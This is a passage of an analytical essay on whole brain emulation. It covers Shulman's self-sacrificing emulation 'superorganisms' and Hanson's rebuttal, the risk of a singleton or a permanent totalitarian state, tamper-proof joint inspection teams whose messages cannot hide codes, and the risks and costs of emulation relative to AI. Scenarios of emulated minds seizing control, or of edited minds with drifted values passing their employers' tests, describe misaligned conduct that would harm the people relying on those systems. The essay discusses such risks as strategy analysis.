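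As Shulman notes, the survey question concerns a person's own successor, not a "copy-sibling" (another copy of the same ancestor, with separate experiences since the copying). Philosophers' answers to a thought experiment are also weak evidence of what anyone would actually do. But Shulman's argument doesn't require most people to agree, because a few willing people could supply a very large number of copies, as with Hanson's contract lawyers.

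### Outbidding and war

The next step works only if wages have already fallen close to the cost of hardware, for the reasons Hanson gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of computing costs $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1.05 in that hour. A superorganism's workers are 20 per cent more productive, so they earn $1.26. Their group can afford to bid the price of computing up to $1.20, and the ordinary emulation then can't pay for the computing she needs to keep running. If she earned $5, the same productivity gap would make her relatively poorer but wouldn't threaten her survival. She would also be safe if she owned her hardware or had enough savings, which is why Shulman limits the claim to self-concerned emulations who depend on wages.

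A superorganism could also limit how many copies it makes to keep their wages up, as Hanson expects some families of copies to do. Shulman adds that shared, stable values would let it keep to this limit without copyright law or courts, and so recover the cost of improving its workers.

Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market. A government might prohibit them, but it would face the problem Bostrom describes, since countries that allowed them would grow faster and could use their wealth to spread their values or disarm their rivals.

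Shulman also gives a military example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other completely by striking first, but the retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. In a population of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, Shulman argues, the loss would be no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day. Recovery would require a tenfold increase, or a little over three doublings, which would take about ten weeks if the population could double every three weeks.

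Deterrence works partly because people fear for their lives, so the example raises a real problem, but it exaggerates the contrast between the two populations. Self-concerned emulations could store backups far from any target, and a strike would then more often destroy their hardware and set them back than kill them. A superorganism would still lose its factories and computers. Shulman expects it to rebuild using the spoils of war, but a first strike that completely destroys the enemy may leave few. Even Hanson, who thinks emulations would have little reason to fear death, expects them to fear war's destruction. The example shows that willingness to die removes one restraint on war, but not that attacking would be worthwhile.

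### A takeover gets easier, and so does a treaty

Shulman argues that emulations make a singleton easier to form. That increases the danger of one with terrible values but reduces the danger of competition that nobody can stop.

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police, who might refuse. A superorganism increases the danger because it could remove this check. It could fill all these posts with billions of copies of one saved state and replace each copy before its opinions changed. There could be one such copy for each of the other residents. Shulman says the same force could protect a liberal constitution, stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

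He also proposes a way for rivals to reach an agreement. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and copies from a different superorganism run each government. They want a treaty against some dangerous technology, but neither will let foreign inspectors wander around its laboratories. So they set up a joint team with copies from both sides:

- The team runs inside a program whose code is open to everyone and which protects the copies from tampering.
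- All its members see the same sensor feeds, and each has a separate way to warn the outside world of a violation.
- Messages out of the team are public, and short enough that nobody can hide a code in them.
- The program regularly returns the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget what they saw and neither country can use it to plan an attack.

With enough teams and countries, such a system could grow into a singleton that no single superorganism controlled. Hanson's book describes a smaller version of the idea, in which two emulations put copies of themselves into a "safe" that returns only one bit of information. This lets one emulation show the other that she would agree if she knew the secret, without revealing it.

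The proposal works only if inspectors can trust the machines that run them. It also faces the problem of finding every computer that matters, which Hanson raised with Hughes. Cheap inspectors help with the search, but they can't check hardware they don't suspect exists.

Shulman also argues that competition would start before any treaty, so by the time superorganisms reach an agreement, selection may already have given them quite inhuman values. He suggests that people should choose, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully, so that whichever groups later form a singleton start out benevolent. This can help only if somebody controls who gets scanned first and is not too rushed to take that care.

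### Burning the cosmic commons

One of Shulman's reasons for wanting a singleton comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), which tries to predict what a wave of alien colonists would look like and does not discuss emulations. In the paper, colonists spread from star to star by sending out "seeds", which use the resources at each new "oasis" to build and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied aims, that nobody coordinates them, and that an unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever lands first.

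The expected number of seeds that reach the next oasis is G = R/(C × A), where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Colonists at the front must travel as fast as they can while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were regularly above 1, some of them could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying farther and accepting fewer survivors. So at the front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, and colonists put all their resources into speed.

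Sturdier seeds are a great advantage in such a race. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then equivalent to a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

Shulman concludes from this that competing colonists could evolve to spend almost all accessible resources on faster colonisation and leave almost nothing for lives worth living. Hanson, however, compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched", and his model predicts large quantities of unused resources behind the front. People who were content to arrive late could still use them. Hanson says these slower waves of colonists are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

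The race also need not favour colonists who care only about expansion. Colonists with broader aims could travel just as fast and postpone those aims until there was nowhere new to reach. The expansion of the universe limits how much of it they can reach, so a tiny handicap has limited time to compound. This strategy requires great patience and values that stay fixed over immense periods. Digital error correction might make it possible to keep values fixed for that long.

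The model matters to Shulman mainly because it implies a deadline for forming a singleton, which has to happen before colonists disperse. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) explains why. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and invention slow, nobody can catch the leaders, and threats from home lose their force. The 1998 model is somewhat reassuring about timing, since under its assumptions colonists shouldn't leave in earnest until growth slows.

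Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He thinks these colonists could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives, so he doesn't see the outcome as the total loss that Bostrom and Shulman fear.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He reads the paper as claiming that evolution leads to superorganisms because the benefits of sharing values outweigh the drawbacks, and that this is especially true of emulations. He thinks both claims overstate how much coordination requires shared values.

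Hanson disputes the general claim by observing that values match closely within one animal's brain, less closely within a family, and even less across a species. Similarly, members of a team or firm share more than members of a nation do. He suspects that Shulman imagines values as a small file that a large mind can store anywhere using almost no resources. But a mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it, and parts that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. Even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. If more sharing turned out to be worthwhile, Hanson says, this would only imply that groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one group should cover the world.

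He objects that constant resetting destroys learning. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that insists on a single version must use the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He is also sceptical about engineering extra loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

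He argues that property, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the gains Shulman wants. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and more efficient farmers could replace them even if neighbours didn't share the same values. Before making a copy, an emulation can even agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay. Accepting such terms requires much less than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

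In an addition to the post, Hanson concedes that employers will train one emulation intensively and then use copies of her for a range of tasks. He expects those copies to share values and so coordinate "a bit better", but sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### Insects, firms and armies

Both sides rely heavily on comparisons with things that aren't emulations. Shulman compares his superorganisms to multicellular bodies and insect colonies, which show that selection can produce individuals that die for close relatives. But they are poor evidence for a worldwide group, because neighbouring ant colonies often fight. Hanson's examples of firms and nations are evidence that large human groups struggle to share values, but those groups couldn't reset their members to an earlier state, as Shulman proposes doing with emulations.

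The concern about lost learning is better supported, since people get better at jobs by doing them. How much it matters depends on the job. A copy who checks documents for an hour may lose little by forgetting them, but a detective who forgot every case would do the job badly. Shulman's method allows for new snapshots after training, but each one needs another round of loyalty tests, so a group has to trade experience against certainty about its members' motives. Nobody can measure that trade-off until there are emulations to test.

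Hanson's case for contracts has the most historical support, but contracts need someone to enforce them. Some of Shulman's most important examples, such as illegal copying, political action and war, involve situations where courts are weak or absent. Hanson's post also doesn't discuss the joint inspection teams. These teams let superorganisms with different values cooperate, so his argument that one set of values can't spread across the world doesn't rule them out.

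In *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expects property and markets to organise most of life, and firms and cities to need strong policies against favouritism within clans. But he writes that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans, partly because a leader could run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in posts that require great trust. Such a ruler would have some of the advantages Shulman describes, even if not everyone in the world shared her values.

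## Yudkowsky on altered minds and AI built from brain research

Shulman cites Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger that competition could force risky changes on emulated minds. The cited chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is mostly about AI. Yudkowsky discusses emulations because some people might find them a more reassuring route to superhuman intelligence. Scientists would scan a person neuron by neuron, then slowly upgrade her until she is smarter than anyone alive.

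Yudkowsky explains why the upgrades could go wrong, but his discussion of them doesn't mention emulations competing for work. The argument about competition comes from the economics in Hanson and Shulman. The combined argument needs both the claim that altering a brain can damage it and the claim that competitors would gain by doing it anyway.

### Why an edited mind might go mad

Yudkowsky thinks editing a brain is risky because its parts evolved together, so each works only within a narrow range set by the others. Engineers can build a machine with safety margins and expect to upgrade it later, but natural selection did not favor brains that were easy to redesign. He notes that merely changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. He expects the risk to a person's sanity to grow as edits take her brain further from the ordinary human design.

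Some medicines are milder examples. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and sedatives such as Valium impair the formation of new memories. An editor could change an emulation much more precisely, because every synapse is a number in a file. The editor could also restore a saved copy after a failure, which isn't possible with a patient. Insanity is therefore less of a threat to a careful project, because a mad copy would usually be easy to notice and could then be replaced.

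A change of values is harder to catch. A theory from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, helps explain how one could happen. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) divides the brain into two kinds of machinery. The cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem have other functions, including producing the innate drives behind human social instincts. If he is right, an edit to the second group could directly change what a person cares about. An edit that only sped up learning might also change her values, because her old drives would be guiding a kind of mind they had never guided before.

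An edited copy might work harder and care slightly less about other people. She may pass every test her employer sets, which gives the employer a commercial reason to copy her. Saved files from before the edit don't help if nobody wants to restore them.

Yudkowsky counts an unstable or malicious enhanced human as a global catastrophic risk, and he first asks whether such a person could build a self-improving AI. Speed adds to the danger, because a mind running at a million times human speed would get a year of thought every 31 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours. He argues that slow human hands would not hold such a mind back, because it could use the time to find a quick way of building faster tools. His example is molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, though he admits that the details are guesswork.

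In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone would upgrade an emulation before somebody built AI. He compared the plan to building a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird. Anyone who understood flight well enough to do that would find it easier to build the jet from scratch. This is a good argument against upgrading brains first, but a much weaker one against Hanson's emulation economy, which needs copies and hardly any upgrades. Against that economy, Yudkowsky argues separately that technology able to scan a brain in enough detail to copy it would already have shown researchers a lot about how brains work.

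### From a danger to a hope

Yudkowsky's (2006) draft of the chapter, written two years before publication, already contained the main reason for preferring emulations to AI. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, while all humans share the same basic emotions. A kind person who becomes an emulation starts with a moral outlook that nobody knows how to program. He said he would be "pleasantly surprised" if enhanced humans built a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one, but he chose to work on AI mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time.

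He now puts much more weight on enhancement. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for halting development of superhuman AI. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* calls human enhancement the most promising of several things to try after the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are not close to solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. They are especially worried that researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely looks good. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves.

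The website also has an answer to the sanity problem. Enhanced researchers would only need to become smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while turning into one. Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhancement to go slowly, with visibly altruistic people working in a well-designed institution. They accept that others could reasonably fear a power grab. They also say the researchers may need decades, so the plan can't run alongside a race to build AI.

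The enhancement they have in mind is mostly biological. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, recommends reading on embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but nothing specifically on emulation. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has said that he and Soares want smarter humans to take over alignment research, and gave uploading as an example of how to get them. Yudkowsky was also fairly receptive to emulation as a route to superintelligence in a discussion with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap.

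So Yudkowsky now treats emulation mainly as a hope, but one that depends on stopping AI first, and he gives it less attention than genetics. The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, similarly says that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification as a main way out, or the main one, if the world can delay AI for a while.

Benson-Tilsen supports this with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce existential risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence is probably safer. The test is a reasonable check on status quo bias, but it only covers intelligence. Emulation would also make some people fast and easy to copy, and the test doesn't show whether those changes are safe.

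Some people want emulation for its speed. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses researcher David Dalrymple's plan to upload human minds by 2040. The plan appeals to them because alignment researchers could run faster without becoming more productive per hour of thought, and a mind from a human might be easier to trust than a language model. Critics of such plans reply that humans are fairly safe now partly because no one person is vastly more powerful than everyone else. Even a kind emulation could make a terrible mistake if she became superintelligent and ran for millions of subjective years. Uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly would reduce this danger but give up some of the speed.

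Byrnes also objects that smarter people would get better at building AI as well as at making it safe, so the balance between the two might stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed halt is meant to prevent this, and their case for enhancement is much weaker without it.

### Emulations that nobody finishes

All of this assumes that somebody completes an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post apparently by Benson-Tilsen and probably from 2026, is about what happens if nobody does. He agrees that a true human emulation would be worth its risks, because the emulated person could enhance herself and perhaps stop anyone from building a deadly AI. But researchers would make partial emulations first, and AI developers could use those without waiting for a complete one. He suggests, using illustrative figures, that solving anywhere from 5 to 95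 per cent of the problem would be bad for the world.

He defines a partial emulation very broadly, as anything that reproduces part of what makes brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. He often uses the term for the methods of making such models too. Under this definition, partial emulations will almost certainly come first, but many of them may be harmless. The argument therefore depends on how useful the important ones would be to someone building AI.

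Benson-Tilsen expects many stopping points because some parts of the problem are much easier than others. Researchers can map a small brain before a large one, and they can record activity near the surface more easily than activity deep inside. They understand electrical signals lasting milliseconds better than the changes in genes and cell structure that take hours or days. To skip the dangerous intermediate stages, a project would need something like a scanner that produced no useful data for 95 per cent of its development and then captured a whole brain at once.

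A single secret project could try to copy a whole brain before publishing anything. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably fail, because the work would take many years and people who left would take their knowledge with them. Outsiders might also copy the approach after learning only that it worked. Secrecy would be even harder than usual because the final product requires powerful intermediate ones. A team could probably copy a piece of cortex before it could copy a whole brain.

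The project could instead try to copy a brain while learning as little as possible about it. Hanson's comparison with porting software makes this sound feasible, since the engineer never learns how the accounting program works. But the engineer must know the rules of the old programming language. In a brain, those rules include how neurons change as a person learns, which may be just what an AI developer wants to know. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone could finish without testing small pieces and building models of them.

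Leaving out the slow changes would protect that secret, but the copy might behave like the original for only about 30 seconds and would then be unable to form new memories or concepts. He guesses that it would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Researchers who can't measure some part of the brain might train a substitute for it. For example, if they don't know how a certain kind of synapse changes over a day, they could put an adjustable component in its place and tune it until the whole model performs well. Scientists have already built fruit-fly models by fitting some parameters to the fly's behaviour or to success at a task.

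The training rewards any component that does the job, and probably only a small fraction of the ways to do it match how a human synapse works. The model might resemble a particular person for half a minute, then slowly drift from her as it learned by inhuman rules. Benson-Tilsen points out that every gap filled this way weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that it started as a human being. Filling gaps this way would also show AI developers how to turn incomplete brain data into a more capable machine.

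Bostrom made a related point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the book, he warned that an AI built from a few insights about the brain could be very unlike a human. Even a rough copy of a whole brain might manage some human tasks but be alien in other ways. Such brain-derived AI could have much of an emulation's ability without being much like a human.

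Benson-Tilsen concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. He says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far, which may be true but makes his argument hard to test against history. His best evidence that developers want such results is a company called Flourish, which he says has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't establish that a half-finished emulation would supply what the company is looking for.

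### Which brain research is dangerous?

Byrnes has replied to the post at length. He agrees that a group setting out to build a true human emulation would probably do more harm than good. But he would judge each research project by what people learn from it rather than by whether it counts as partial emulation, and he thinks people mostly learn the right things from connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons.

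Byrnes's 2023 argument relies on his division of the brain. A map of the cortex mainly records what one animal has learned, like a machine-learning model's trained parameters without the algorithm that trained them. Further maps would therefore reveal only a little about how brains learn, which he wants to keep from AI developers for as long as possible.

The hypothalamus and brainstem are different because they contain many small circuits with specialised jobs. A map should help a lot in explaining these circuits. Byrnes hopes it would eventually show how human brains produce compassion, so that developers of brain-like AI would know how to build something similar. In his reply to the post, he estimates that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate the job would take centuries, so he wants maps that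 show researchers which groups to study first.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want maps of the deep regions involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. They point out that the cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex mapped so far don't include these regions.

Byrnes's distinction is plausible, but a wiring diagram alone can't establish it. He acknowledges that the diagram leaves out a lot, such as the chemical signals that spread outside synapses, and that researchers would still need theory and follow-up experiments. Those experiments might reveal learning rules as well as drives. He also thinks the order of discovery matters greatly and that most of the best researchers are working on the wrong half.

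Benson-Tilsen answers that his argument was never mainly about projects that only make maps. He is still wary of them, because people have often justified risky AI research by saying it would help safety more than it helped AI. He compares funders to customers at a used-car lot who know there is probably a good car but can't tell which one. Byrnes thinks they should inspect the car. Much of their disagreement is about AI strategy. Benson-Tilsen wants to delay superhuman AI for as long as possible and is pessimistic about solving alignment soon. Byrnes doesn't think delay can last forever, so he will accept a small acceleration in return for knowledge that might make AI safer.

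How large would the acceleration be? A 2026 memo on funding emulation research estimates that spending $100 million before the arrival of human-level AI would bring it forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two guesses:

- Neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of current progress in AI.
- An extra $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.

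The product is 0.21 per cent of a year, or roughly 0.8 days. Less favourable guesses raise it to about four days. The lower figure is based partly on the main advances in deep learning, few of which owed much to brain research. The memo's higher figure comes from considering a 20 per cent chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough that saves AI developers five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10 per cent of progress.

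This usefully corrects the idea that every grant for emulation research is dangerous, but it doesn't refute the post's main claim. The memo averages over many projects that find nothing useful to AI, so a small grant can have a tiny expected effect even if success would be very harmful. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with a project that gets close to a human emulation, which would cost far more than $100 million and would probably make its most dangerous discoveries late.

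The answer also depends on how people build human-level AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route. If developers reach human-level AI with today's methods instead, partial emulations may come too late to matter.

### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even if a project avoids all this and produces a faithful emulation, the danger from AI would still lie ahead. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of superhuman AI, whereas AI that came first and went well could help to manage emulation and every later technology.

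The second transition might be safer than it would otherwise have been, since fast emulated researchers could work on alignment. To see what that is worth, let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first. Let e be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the remaining risk from AI after that. Emulation first is safer only if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) < a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulations would cut the risk from AI from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. Total risk would then fall only if the arrival of emulations itself carried a risk below 12.5 per cent. If that risk were 5 per cent, a successful emulation project would leave a total risk of 24 per cent. But if half of such projects produced only partial emulations and ended in brain-derived AI with a 40 per cent risk, the average would be 32 per cent, and trying for emulation first would be a mistake because the risk without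 it was 30 per cent.

Bostrom thought it very unclear whether it would be safer overall to develop emulation or AI first. He concluded that putting emulation first should appeal mainly to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to handle AI. Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic. If the risk from AI is 95 per cent and emulations could cut it to 50, then even with a 30 per cent risk from emulations themselves, the total would be 65 per cent, which is terrible but still lower. Someone can therefore share all of Yudkowsky's fears about editing minds and still want emulations to come first.

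## The view that AI arrives first and emulations cost too much

Whether emulation or AI should come first matters only if people can still choose the order. The 2026 memo that estimated emulation funding would hasten AI only slightly also argues that they probably can't. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but puts human emulation decades away. It also predicts that emulated workers, once they exist, will be far too expensive to compete with AI. If both claims are right, Hanson's forecast fails at the second link in the chain, and the copied workers who transform the economy will be AIs rather than emulated people.

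### Does AI still count as hard?

In 1994, Hanson made his argument conditional on the economy still needing human labour. The economy still needs it at the end of 2026, but may not for long.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. It calls this the model's "time horizon". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

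AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So people still supply judgement that AI lacks, which is the kind of labour Hanson's condition requires.

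*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will probably surpass a team of the world's best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Under the forecasters' own models, an acceleration this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance. Those models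 were probably wrong somewhere, and Lifland and colleagues haven't determined where.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons grew at METR's rate, they would make up the factor of 41 in about 19 months, or 5.4 doublings. The delay would be longer if they grew more slowly, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October.

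The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Other forecasters have also moved their dates, though not as far as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

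Whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2040 hardly affects which technology comes first, because forecasts for emulation are later. Max Schons, whom the memo quotes, puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Anders Sandberg's median date is 2064, according to the undated web page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. The memo's author thinks Schons's date is for a generic human brain that can't learn, which is far less than a copy of a skilled person such as a lawyer.

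AI could speed up the neuroscience. But an AI able to bring emulation forward by 20 years would probably be doing the work of top human scientists already, so Hanson's condition would have failed before anyone scanned a person. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for decades while people could still do important work that it couldn't, or governments would have to stop it.

### A year in the laboratory

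The memo also asks how long emulation would take if AI capable of doing all the research arrived tomorrow. Such an AI could design the experiments and trace neurons through the images at little cost, but it would still have to wait for living cells and chemical reactions. The memo's schedule has three stages:

- **Learning how neurons change, 3 to 12 months.** Researchers grow neurons, stimulate them and measure what happens inside. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and they need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them.
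- **Testing on a mouse, 2 to 4 months.** They scan a mouse's brain, run the model and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A mistake means starting another round.
- **Scanning a person, 2 to 4 months.** Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many machines are available.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks that six months might be possible if everything worked the first time, but that over a year is more realistic.

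Even that assumes an enormous amount of equipment. According to the memo, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, so a scan lasting two to four months would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000. The world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Good enough molecular simulations might replace most of the cell experiments, but someone would still have to build the microscopes.

The first emulation would have to compete with AI at least a year more advanced than the AI that helped create it. AI would improve a lot in that year if it improves as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect.

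A halt to AI development could remove that competition. Suppose governments stop AI just after it becomes able to finish the neuroscience, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts the T months needed for emulation is e^(−hT). If T is 12 and h is 1/24, the probability is about 61 per cent. The author multiplies two guesses of 10 per cent to get only a 1 per cent chance of a world in which emulations would be useful and countries could agree to such a halt. A halt that began before AI could do the neuroscience might have to last for decades.

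### What it takes to run one brain

Hanson assumed in 1994 that emulating a brain at normal speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. He imagined running the emulation on nanomechanical computers of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler had described. It could then have a body 7 millimetres tall, think about 260 times faster than a human and use about 16 watts. The faster thinking would suit the body, which would be about 260 times shorter than a person's and could move correspondingly faster. Billions of these workers could share one high-rise building.

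The memo starts from a much more detailed model of a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memo uses a version with five electrical compartments in each neuron, which advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations a second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷
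- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, and most of it is unnecessary, because a neuron in the cortex fires one to five times a second while the program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating everything that has changed since the last one, a synapse that receives one signal a second needs about 100 operations a second rather than 80,000.

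The memo assumes that the whole model needs 10 to 50 times less computation, rather than 800 times less, because the neurons still need an update at every step and the chips handle scattered signals badly. Letting the synapses learn roughly doubles the computation, and lower-precision arithmetic offsets some of that increase. The final estimate is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Memory then becomes the main constraint. The machine has to store the strength, connections and recent history of every synapse, including the inactive ones, which takes about 3.5 petabytes. The memo measures hardware in Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the emulation would need about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips and its lowest of 10,000 both assume that programmers can delete the weakest synapses without spoiling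 the emulation, which nobody has shown for such detailed models. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

| | Hanson in 1994 | The 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second at human speed | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Memory | 10¹⁵ bits | About 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ bits |
| Speed-up | About 260 | At most about 5 |
| Hardware for one emulation | A computer that fits in a 7 mm body | 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips |
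| How many could run | Billions in one building | About 2,000 on all the world's AI chips in 2026 |

An emulation that matched Hanson's figures would be expensive to run on today's chips too. About 15 H100s could do 10¹⁵ operations a second for $30 an hour. But holding 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, in memory would take almost 1,600 H100s and cost over $3,000 an hour. An emulation economy would therefore need cheap, fast memory even more than fast processors.

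### Why not a thousand times faster?

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes roughly 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. A chip has 100 microseconds per step at human speed, and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed. At five times human speed it has 20 microseconds, which is enough for the neurons, the synapses and the network, but at ten times it has only 10, which is too short even for the neurons.

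More chips would shorten the calculation but raise the hourly cost. A message takes about a microsecond to cross the network and return, and beyond a hundredfold speed-up, each step would last less than that. The typical emulation in *The Age of Em* runs at a thousand times human speed, which would leave a tenth of a microsecond per step.

Present machines impose these limits, not physics. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, and better networks could get closer to that speed. Signals in a real brain take milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so chips that model different regions might not have to exchange data at every step. The memo's ceiling of five is a reasonable guess for the first emulations, but it is poor evidence of what engineers could do after decades of work.

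Existing simulations are much slower. In 2024, researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120th of real time. If each chip also cost $2 an hour, simulating one hour of brain activity would cost about $3.4 million. The memo's $40,000 figure therefore depends on large improvements that nobody has demonstrated at this scale.

The number of copies is just as far from Hanson's forecast. The memo uses an outside projection that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If emulations used all of them, they could run 2,000 people at the first date and 5,000 at the second. With 1 per cent of the chips, they could run 20 and then 50. For copies to outnumber eight billion humans, if each copy still needed as many chips, the stock of chips would have to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for more than 15 years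 after 2027.

### When a copy becomes cheaper than a person

In the memo, the benchmark is a senior knowledge worker who costs $200 an hour. An emulation running at human speed costs $40,000 per hour of thought. At five times human speed, the same hardware produces five hours of thought each hour, at $8,000 apiece. The emulation therefore costs 40 to 200 times as much as the human.

Costs must halve log₂(40) = 5.3 times to close the smaller gap and log₂(200) = 7.6 times to close the larger one. If they halve every 2 to 2.5 years, roughly the past trend for AI chips, this takes 11 to 19 years. Cheaper workers are harder to undercut:

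| Hourly cost of the human worker | Halvings needed | Years at 2 to 2.5 years each |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5.3 to 7.6 | 11 to 19 |
| $20 | 8.6 to 11 | 17 to 27 |
| $2 | 12 to 14.3 | 24 to 36 |

The past trend describes computing power, but the emulation mainly needs memory, which may get cheaper more slowly. If the cost halves every four years, the emulation would take 21 to 31 years to become as cheap as the $200 worker.

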